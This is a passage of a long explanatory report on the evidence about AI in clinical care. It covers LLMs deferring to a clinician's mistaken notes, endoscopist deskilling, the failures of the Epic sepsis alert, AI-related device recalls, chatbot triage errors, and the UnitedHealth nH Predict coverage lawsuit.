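When a physician gives an AI a mistaken diagnosis, the AI may repeat it, and the physician could easily take that for confirmation. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 61 published hospital cases to 21 configurations of eight models, first without and then with notes from a fictional clinician who had missed the correct diagnosis. With the notes, the models included the right diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on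 average. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's barely fell. The notes also proposed harmful next steps. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps that expert raters thought could kill the patient, and even Gemini 3 Pro at its higher reasoning setting repeated 11%.

Lopez and colleagues tested two fixes. In the first, they ran each model 20 times on the same case and kept only the recommendations that appeared in more than half the runs, which cut the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%. In the second, they told the model that the clinician was unsure, which restored the lost accuracy in the three newer models they tried it on. A simpler fix is to have the physician and the AI answer separately, then show each the other's answer.

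### Does using AI erode the skill needed to check it?

Reviewers can rarely catch errors in a task they can no longer do themselves. Deskilling, the loss of skill after relying on automation, would therefore weaken every remedy above. The best-known evidence is Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues' *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

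In late 2021, four Polish colonoscopy centres installed AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, then used it only on some days. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations from the three months before installation with AI-free examinations from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Differences in the patients' age and sex did not explain the drop.

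But this was an observational study, so other changes that winter could have contributed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took.

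The results with the AI switched on are also hard to explain by deskilling alone. On those days the centres found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI, although the difference was not significant after adjustment. Either the AI made up for only part of the lost skill, or changes in the patients and workload had lowered detection both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues favour the first explanation. They add that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI, because using it had already weakened the unaided performance of the doctors it was compared with.

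Sánchez found no other direct evidence of deskilling in clinicians, and a newer study did not find the effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in an examination.

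| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. Some of the less experienced doctors performed few examinations in the last phase, and they had gained well over a year of practice by then, which could hide a decline in their performance.

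Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The Polish result may therefore reflect a temporary habit of looking less carefully, which fades once doctors stop using AI. Doctors would then not lose their skill permanently, but hospitals would still have a problem on the day the software fails, when they most need doctors' unaided skill and the doctors have had no time to recover it.

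### When the AI does better alone

All of these remedies assume that a human reviewer improves on the AI, but in several trials the reviewer did not. In Goh, Gallo and colleagues' *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), GPT-4 alone scored 92% and physicians using it scored 76%. This evidence is weaker than those figures suggest, because the AI's score came from three runs on six cases, with a prompt that the researchers had refined beforehand, and its 16-point lead over physicians working without it had a confidence interval of 2 to 30 points. Everett and colleagues used the same cases and nearly closed the gap with their structured comparison. Physicians working with their AI scored 85% and 82%, which was not significantly different from the AI's own average of 87%, so the better design helped physicians catch up with the AI but not measurably improve on it.

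In August 2026 Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors took this argument further in the medical journal *JAMA*. They predicted that autonomous AI would probably be ready for some real medical tasks by 2030, and argued that keeping a physician in the loop may make care worse. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), they rely partly on a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. It found that working together improved results when people were better than the model at a task, but when the model was better, adding a person made the results worse than the model's own. They make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians.

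The argument is stronger than most physicians would like, but the evidence comes almost entirely from written cases and simulations. In a written case, somebody has already questioned the patient, examined her and decided which facts to include. Some of the comparisons also favor the AI. In one described by Medical Economics, a Microsoft system reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians who had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. According to epocrates, two of the four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care. However, most of the models in these studies are now well out of date, and their successors are considerably better at this kind of reasoning, so the AI's lead on written cases has probably grown.

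In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), the American Medical Association's chief executive, John Whyte, replied that "physicians have to be in the loop" and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want treatment from an LLM. That is a fair point about what patients want, but it doesn't address whether a physician's review makes the diagnosis more accurate. A better reason for caution, given in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, is medicine's decades of experience with quality improvement. A trial that randomly assigned real patients to AI with or without a physician's review and followed their health would do much more to settle the question than another set of written cases.

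### When a second check adds information

Whether human review helps depends on whether the reviewer makes different mistakes from the AI and on what happens when the two disagree. Both matter more than how good the reviewer is. Suppose an AI gives yes or no answers on 1,000 scans and gets 50 wrong, while a radiologist reading the same scans alone would get 100 wrong. Whenever they disagree, a second radiologist takes a fresh look and is right 90% of the time.

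If the errors are independent, the first radiologist is wrong on 10% of the 50 scans the AI gets wrong, the same rate as on other scans, so both are wrong on only 5. If the errors are correlated, perhaps because the same blurry images mislead both, she might be wrong on 40 of the 50. In the last column below, she sees the AI's answer first and approves all 50 errors.

| | Independent errors | Correlated errors | Signature only |
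|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, radiologist right | 45 | 10 | 0 |
| AI right, radiologist wrong | 95 | 60 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 40 | 50 |
| Disagreements for the second radiologist | 140 | 70 | 0 |
| Errors left at the end | 19 | 47 | 50 |

When the radiologist's errors are independent of the AI's, her check removes 31 of the AI's 50 mistakes. When their errors are correlated, it removes 3, even though she is just as accurate overall. In the last column, her name is on all 1,000 reports but she removes none of the mistakes.

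The result also depends on the second radiologist. If the first had the final say, the hospital would end up with her 100 errors, twice as many as the AI would have made alone. Adding a careful, honest and fairly skilled person can therefore make a good system worse. If the first radiologist's errors are independent of the AI's, the second has to be right in more than about 68% of disagreements for the arrangement to beat the AI.

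A reviewer's errors are most likely to differ from the AI's when she has information that the AI lacks. A doctor can get new information by examining the patient, and an underwriter by phoning the applicant's employer. If the doctor only rereads the notes that the AI summarised, she mostly repeats its work, and any error in the notes will affect both conclusions. Their errors also become more alike if she sees the AI's answer before forming her own, or if the AI is given her answer first.

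A hospital or bank can find out which column it is in by having reviewers judge a random sample of cases without the AI's answers, then checking both sets of answers against an expert panel's judgment or the later outcome. If the reviewers miss nearly all the cases that the AI misses, their time would be better spent gathering facts that the AI never had.

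## What harm has AI caused in patient care?

Most of the experiments on over-trust and human review used written cases or simulations, so no patient could be harmed. Evidence about real patients is scarcer and varies widely in quality. The strongest comes from studies that measured how a deployed system affected patients or how often it failed on them. Incident reports are weaker because they record only that something went wrong while a device was in use. Laboratory tests measure wrong answers to invented cases, so they give reason to expect harm but don't show that any patient was harmed.

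### Ranking patients by cost instead of illness

The clearest measured harm came from a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to pick patients for extra care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published an audit of it in *Science* in 2019. Its designers had trained it to predict how much each patient would cost, assuming that sicker people cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm scored Black patients as healthier than they were. Black patients made up 17.7% of the patients it selected. Removing the disparity would have raised their share to 46.5%.

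AI's role is unusually clear here, because the score put patients forward for the programme and the researchers could rerun the ranking with a different target. They did not follow the patients who missed out, so they measured the loss of care but not any illness or deaths that may have followed. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a hospital that had checked only how accurately it predicted costs would have found nothing wrong.

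The drop in Polish endoscopists' unaided detection rates is the other candidate for measured harm, but its cause is still in doubt.

### The Epic sepsis alert

Epic Systems, a US company that sells electronic record software to hospitals, released a sepsis alert model in 2018. The model calculated a risk score from data in the patient's record and alerted staff when the score passed a cut-off. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it, although the best evidence that it worked came from Epic.

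Three years later, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published the first large outside test of the model, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They checked the model's scores for 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, over ten months in 2018 and 2019. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, substantially worse than the figure Epic had reported. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

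Those patients had 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The alert missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%, according to the NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute. It also went off in 18% of all stays, or about 6,900. Only 843 of those involved sepsis, so roughly seven in eight were false alarms.

Doctors and nurses recognised many of the 1,709 cases that the software missed, so the number of missed cases is not a count of patients harmed. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that for 7% of sepsis patients, about 180 people, the alert picked up a case that clinicians had missed. The software raised alerts in about 38 hospital stays for each of these patients. The tool may have done some good, because some of the 180 could have had treatment sooner as a result of the alert.

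The false alarms matter because staff who see many of them come to distrust every alarm and respond more slowly, even to true ones. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect, known as alert fatigue. Nobody counted how many Michigan patients suffered in this way, or how many waited longer because a nurse took the absence of an alert as a good sign. The Michigan study showed that the tool failed at its task. It is reasonable to infer that the tool also injured patients, but the study didn't test this.

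The two sets of figures differed partly because they were based on different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he called imprecise. The Michigan team used diagnostic criteria from US health agencies. At other hospitals, AUCs ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

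The first version also had a design flaw because it used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so the score could rise too late for a warning to be useful. In 2022 Epic released a second version that addressed this and let each hospital tune the model on its own past patients.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version of the sepsis model on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had tuned it first. To make the sites comparable, the researchers set each site's cut-off so that the alert caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

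| Health system | Cut-off score needed | AUC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Alerts per case due within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 0.90 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 20% | 21 |

The new version cuts false alarms by about half, which is a real improvement. The old version, running silently on the same patients, was right about only 7% to 14% of those it flagged. When the new version was right, it typically gave between 1.4 and 7.1 hours' notice before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. But staff would still have to deal with at least 21 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours.

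The cut-offs in the table show why a hospital has to test the alert locally. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have missed well over 40% of its sepsis cases. The 60% figure also overstates the share of Michigan's cases that the alert would have caught early, because the analysis left out patients who already met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count came back and the model could score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, and if they are included, the alert would have given advance warning of about 42% of cases.

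By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 health care organisations still ran the first. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether either version saves lives. The better results for sepsis software come from hospitals that also changed how staff work with it. Nguyen and colleagues review one such system, Sepsis Watch, in which a rapid-response nurse looks at each warning and decides whether to call the doctor. Patients got antibiotics sooner after it was introduced.

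### Bad advice that reached the notes

An AI error can also enter a patient's record, where the next clinician may take it as fact. Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, gave its staff a button that sent their visit notes to GPT-4o and returned advice. Most of the staff are clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe but are not physicians. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 of these visits from mid-2024.

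The reviewers found invented or mistaken content in 50 of the model's responses (3.4%). In one, the model took "FGC", short for "fair general condition", to mean "female genital circumcision". The model gave potentially harmful advice in 115 responses (7.8%), most often by recommending an inappropriate medicine. Clinicians included all or part of 67 of these recommendations in their final notes. The reviewers followed up and found no patient who had been harmed as a result.

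AI's role is fairly clear in this study because the reviewers could compare the notes before and after the model's advice. Of the clinicians' unaided first drafts, 547 (37%) raised a safety concern. The model nearly always addressed the problem, but its advice led clinicians to fix only 118 (22%) of these drafts. By simple count the tool removed more risks than it added, but clinicians adopted 58% of its harmful recommendations.

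These figures describe a tool that comments on a clinician's notes. They are a poor guide to AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the whole note, because scribes can make other errors, such as mishearing a dose.

### Surgical navigation and device recalls

Incident reports describe much graver injuries but are much weaker evidence of what caused them. The most prominent case, described in Reuters' February 2026 investigation *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, concerns TruDi, a navigation system that shows a surgeon where an instrument is inside a patient's head during sinus surgery. In TruDi's first three years or so on the market, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. In 2021 Acclarent, the company that sold TruDi,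 announced that it had added machine learning to the system. Over the next four years the FDA received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, in which at least 10 people were injured. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

Reports per year rose roughly ninefold. Nobody can say whether each operation became more dangerous without knowing how often surgeons used TruDi in each period, though the rise would be alarming if use had stayed the same. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports of the same incident, and it warns against assigning blame from reports alone.

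Both stroke patients are suing in Texas and allege that the AI contributed to their injuries. One patient also alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology before adding it to TruDi. Reuters could not verify these allegations. Acclarent denies them, and Integra LifeSciences, which bought the company in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence" that links TruDi or its AI to any injury. The same surgeon performed both operations.

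A recall record gives the allegations limited support. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023), one version of the software showed the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong place, which could lead to a leak of spinal fluid or damage to the skull base. The FDA gave the cause as "Software Design Change". The lawsuits describe the same kind of fault, but the record doesn't mention AI, and the patients who are suing had their sinuses widened with a balloon, not scraped with a curette.

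Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found 182 recalls involving 60 of 950 AI medical devices. Manufacturers blamed diagnostic or measurement errors for 109 of them. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices that the FDA clears by the same route. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 43 recalled devices out of 903. The most common problem, reported for 12 of the recalled devices, was that people had used the device in a way its maker did not expect.

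A recall doesn't mean that anyone was hurt, and it may have nothing to do with AI. A scanner with one AI feature counts as an AI device even if its maker recalls it for an electrical fault. In Ren and colleagues' data, makers recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware but only 2.1% of those that were purely software, which suggests that many of the recalls were for faults unrelated to AI.

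Both groups found more recalls among devices without clinical testing. In Ren and colleagues' data, the rate was 7.8% for devices with no clinical study and 2.6% for devices with one. Most of that gap disappeared when they adjusted for other differences between the devices. For a typical radiology device, they estimated a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty around both figures was far larger than the difference between them. Testing probably makes some difference to recalls, but this evidence is too weak to show how much.

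### Chatbots that advise the public

A patient who asks a chatbot whether to go to hospital has no clinician to check the answer. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service for the public, in January 2026. Within weeks, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) published a test of it, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 30 scenarios, each with and without findings such as laboratory results, and varied details such as the patient's race and sex to get 960 responses. The chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency each time. In 33 of the 64 responses (52%) where the patient should have been told to go to the emergency department immediately, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

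That figure comes from 64 responses about only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), so it does not measure how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In another 128 responses, about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, the chatbot made no such error. Pooling the two sets would lower the rate to 17%, but that number would also depend on which emergencies the researchers picked. The sounder conclusion is that the chatbot handled textbook emergencies well and did badly when the danger lay in how fast the patient was getting worse. In the asthma case, it mentioned the rising carbon dioxide in the patient's blood but treated his ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

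The service's crisis banner, which links to a suicide helpline, also appeared inconsistently. For a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the researchers described only his symptoms, but in none when they added normal blood results, which have no bearing on his suicide risk.

Later models did better on a different test. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4 of 50 responses to high-risk questions about breathing problems, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1.

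A chatbot's score when tested alone can be a poor guide to how well people do when they use it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to use an LLM or whatever they would normally use at home. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when tested alone, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the people without them. The models tested are now old, but even a better model cannot take account of a symptom the user never mentions unless it prompts the user for it.

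All of these tests used invented patients. Studies of AI triage in real primary care are more reassuring. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, gives under-triage rates of 2% to 17.2%, and none of the studies reported a serious adverse event attributable to the AI. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot take patients' histories before urgent care appointments, while human supervisors watched every conversation live and never had to stop one. But these patients then saw a clinician, which someone using a chatbot at home may decide not to do.

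### What the better-tested deployments did differently

The strongest evidence that AI can be used safely comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening in which AI helped decide which mammograms needed a second reader. According to Sánchez, radiologists using the AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening, and did 44% fewer readings.

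The MASAI researchers also counted interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds, to check whether AI led radiologists to overlook dangerous cancers even as it helped them find more. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, so the lighter workload did not lead to more missed cancers. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. The planted-error experiments showed that automation bias can badly mislead radiologists, but in MASAI the AI's good advice evidently outweighed the bad. The researchers did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused trouble.

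Penda Health's later results are more modest. It replaced its button with a version that read the notes automatically and showed a green, yellow or red signal. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes the underlying model.

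Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then tested whether patients did better with the tool. Their randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, gave the tool to 52 clinical officers and had 51 work without it. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care and having had a diagnosis missed. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. However, the two groups of officers had worked in rather different mixes of clinics. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

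The trial showed neither a benefit nor a harm, with a most plausible range from 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 patients. Reviewers rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes as better with AI, which fits Korom and colleagues' result, but patients did not measurably benefit. One reason may be that clinicians often did not fully follow the AI's advice. Experts rated 92% of a sample of 1,000 responses behind the red signals as safe and appropriate, yet clinicians fully followed only 195 of them.

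Unlike hospitals with the Epic alert, both trials had a comparison group of similar patients whom clinicians treated without the AI over the same months. The researchers also chose beforehand which patient outcomes would count, instead of relying on the model's accuracy. The MASAI team published an early safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, and in Kenya an independent board reviewed the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial.

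Penda did not strictly test first, since clinicians used the original tool in 36,670 visits during the three months that the safety review covered. But Penda let outsiders examine the results, including the harmful advice, and then put a revised tool through a harder test. Hundreds of hospitals had the Epic alert for years, and any of them could have checked it against their own patients' records, as Michigan eventually did.

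### Why the count is too low

The people who file incident reports often can't tell whether AI was involved. A surgeon may see an instrument in the wrong place on a screen but can't tell which part of the software put it there. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports to the FDA between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the agency's AI list, and at least 115 of them mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The rest may have had nothing to do with AI, or its role may not have been recorded. Reports can also attribute errors to AI wrongly. Medtronic reviewed 16 reports that its AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms and concluded that the device had done so in only one case.

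Errors of omission leave even less trace, because when an alert doesn't go off there is no event to report. Studies designed to find these errors can also miss them. In the 2026 test of Epic's alert, a patient counted as having sepsis only if clinicians had taken cultures and given antibiotics. If the software and the staff both missed a case, the analysis recorded the patient as not having sepsis and the lack of an alert as correct.

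Even visible harm is hard to attribute to AI without a comparison group. About one in ten of the sepsis patients in that study died in hospital. If a bad alert raised the figure to one in nine, no doctor on the ward would notice, because each death would look like an ordinary death from sepsis. The comparison is also harder once a tool is in routine use. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care and could not switch them off. Benefits go unrecorded too, because nobody files a report when a patient gets antibiotics in time.

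Trials have a comparison group but can miss rare harms. Agweyu and colleagues recorded 33 hospital admissions and deaths across both groups, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the AI. By a standard rule of thumb, if none of *n* patients suffers a given harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, which is one in 1,564 for the trial's 4,693 patients. Penda's clinics handled 78,366 visits in three months of 2024. If clinicians had used the tool in all of them, up to 50 patients could have come to serious harm in that quarter, consistent with the trial's findings. Detecting a modest difference in admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial.

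## How have algorithms been used in decisions on health cover?

A patient can also lose care because her insurer refuses to pay for it, even when no clinician has made a mistake. In the United States, insurers use algorithms to help decide which treatments to cover and for how long. There is less evidence on how this affects patients than on the effects of AI in hospitals. Much of the evidence on insurers comes from lawsuits, in which each side gives an account that supports its own case.

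Most of the disputes concern Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. About half of its members get their cover through Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run largely with public money.

### Where a prediction enters the decision

Insurers decide whether to pay for a treatment before it starts (prior authorisation) and whether to keep paying during a stay (continued-stay review). Both decisions matter a great deal in post-acute care, the nursing and rehabilitation that follow a hospital stay, because few patients can afford it alone for long.

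Prior authorisation is routine in Medicare Advantage and rare in traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, reports nearly 50 million such decisions in Medicare Advantage in 2023 and fewer than 400,000 in traditional Medicare. Wendell Potter is a former Cigna executive who now campaigns against insurers' practices.

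Suppose an 84-year-old woman breaks her hip and moves from hospital to a skilled nursing facility, where she gets daily nursing or therapy. Her insurer's software compares her with earlier patients and predicts a stay of 17 days. The insurer's staff could use that prediction to plan her return home, to choose when to review her progress, or to set the day payment stops. The first two uses are decision support, but stopping payment on the predicted day is an automated decision, even if a person signs the letter telling her about it.

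Even an accurate prediction of how long a patient will stay can be a bad cut-off for payment. If the median stay for patients like her is 17 days, half of them stay longer, and an insurer that stopped paying on day 17 would cut those stays short. Past stays are also an imperfect guide to need. Some earlier patients may have gone home on day 17 because their own insurers stopped paying. If so, the software's predictions would partly reflect insurers' decisions instead of recovery times. The algorithm that ranked patients by cost instead of illness had a similar flaw.

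### The nH Predict lawsuit

The best-documented dispute of this kind is *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, which patients and their families brought in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. It concerns nH Predict, a tool made by naviHealth, a company that manages post-acute care for insurers. naviHealth began managing this care for UnitedHealthcare in July 2019, and UnitedHealthcare's parent, UnitedHealth Group, bought naviHealth in 2020.

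Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Potter, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. UnitedHealth Group accepts in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) that his records show these injuries, that there were appeals on his behalf and that it did not cover his care after the denial. It denies that it used the nH Predict algorithm to end his cover wrongly.

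UnitedHealth Group describes the nH Predict tool most fully in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). The tool estimates how long a patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility, how much function she will regain, how much therapy she will get and how much help she will need afterwards. It also estimates her risk of returning to hospital and shows where similar patients went when they left. In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the plaintiffs say it compares her diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients.

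The two sides disagree about almost everything else.

| Issue | What the plaintiffs allege | What the company says | What the court has done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the tool | It fixes the point at which payment stops | It helps staff and families plan care and discharge | Left the question for later |
| Who denies cover | The tool, in place of doctors | Physicians only, case by case, without relying on the tool | Left the question for later |
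| Freedom of staff to depart from it | Managers set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days and punished staff who deviated | Denies this | Ordered the company to produce evaluation and disciplinary records |
| Appeals | Patients who win soon get another denial | Denies this | Assumed it was true when deciding whether the case could proceed |

According to the company, two groups of staff handle the work. Care coordinators, who are nurses, physical therapists and other licensed professionals, deal with the patient and the facility. They may approve cover but not deny it. If a coordinator can't establish that care is medically necessary, they refer the case to a medical director, a physician who reviews the patient's clinical information and decides. naviHealth has about 2,300 clinicians. About 2,000 are coordinators, of whom about 460 work on prior authorisation and 1,500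 on continued stays. About 122 are medical directors, who get eight to twelve weeks of training.

That is roughly 16 coordinators for each physician. The headcount alone doesn't show whether the physicians had time to disagree, because that depends on how often coordinators referred cases to them.

Even if the company's account is true, the prediction can still affect who loses cover. The company says that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the date of each medical review, although they make the final choice. A patient with a predicted stay of 14 days may therefore face a review a week earlier than one with a prediction of 21. A physician who has never seen the prediction may then deny cover on a date that was based partly on it. The early date can do harm only if she is inclined to approve the discharge that everyone has been planning for, instead of judging the patient's condition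 properly.

The company also says that coordinators have not used the tool in prior authorisation since May 2023, which implies that they did before. It maintains that physicians never relied on the tool to deny care at that stage.

The alleged 1% target would matter more than anything in the software. On a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours, so a coordinator who had to meet it for each patient would have almost no discretion. The target makes more sense as an average over many patients, which would allow exceptions but still reward the coordinator for offsetting each long stay with a short one. Potter reports that the target for 2023 appeared in internal naviHealth documents described by the news site STAT. If the documents confirm the target, it would be a clear case of an employer suppressing disagreement with a model without forbidding it.

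### What the court has decided

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed five of the plaintiffs' seven claims (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025) because federal Medicare law overrides most state law on Medicare Advantage plans, including the state law on which those claims depended. He let the other two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith implied in every contract.

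Both rest on a promise in UnitedHealthcare's plan documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about the care members receive. The question is whether the company kept that promise, which is much narrower than whether nH Predict was accurate or whether each patient needed more care. The company could win even if some of its denials were medically wrong, provided that its staff made them, and it could lose even if the tool's predictions were accurate.

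Tunheim also excused the plaintiffs from the usual requirement to finish Medicare's four levels of appeal before suing, which none of them had done. They alleged that the company answered successful appeals with new denials and paid the few claims that got near the end. If both allegations were true, no patient could have completed the process. A judge assumes at this stage that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so Tunheim did not find that the company had done either thing.

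The plaintiffs then asked for internal documents. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins granted much of what they wanted. The company had to produce:

- its policies on cover in skilled nursing facilities, going back to January 2017, before it used the tool;
- documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers hoped to achieve and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions;
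- documents on the savings in post-acute care that it expected from buying naviHealth;
- evaluations and disciplinary records of coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on post-acute care;
- records of its internal AI Review Board's oversight of the tool, and the names of the board's members.

She refused requests for the tool's data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines because they were irrelevant to the contract claims. Her refusal follows from Tunheim's ruling, but it means the plaintiffs can't rerun the model on past patients, as the researchers who audited the cost-based algorithm did. The case may well establish who made the decisions but not how often the predictions were wrong.

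According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*, UnitedHealth got an extra month to collect the documents because some records were nearly nine years old. The dispute has since turned to whether members should be compensated for excessive premiums. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that they should, because members paid for a review by professionals that they allegedly didn't get. UnitedHealth's proposed defence is the filed-rate doctrine, which stops courts from second-guessing prices that a regulator has approved. Elkins (2026) allowed the company to add this defence at a hearing on 1 September 2026, and it filed its amended answer three days later.

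The court has not yet decided whether the plaintiffs may sue on behalf of all affected members. In May, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave them until 31 December to ask for permission and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. The court has since extended the deadline for the plaintiffs' experts and told both sides to propose new dates for other steps, so the timetable may slip.

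Humana, another large insurer that used naviHealth, faces a similar lawsuit in Kentucky. *Judge* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that the judge also let part of that suit proceed because it concerns whether the insurance contract permits AI in claims review.

### Why reversed appeals don't give an error rate

The plaintiffs' most quoted claim is that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". They base it on an allegation that patients who challenge a denial win more than 90% of the time. The company denies that this figure describes its own decisions. Even if the figure were right, it wouldn't be an error rate, because it covers only the denials that patients challenged.

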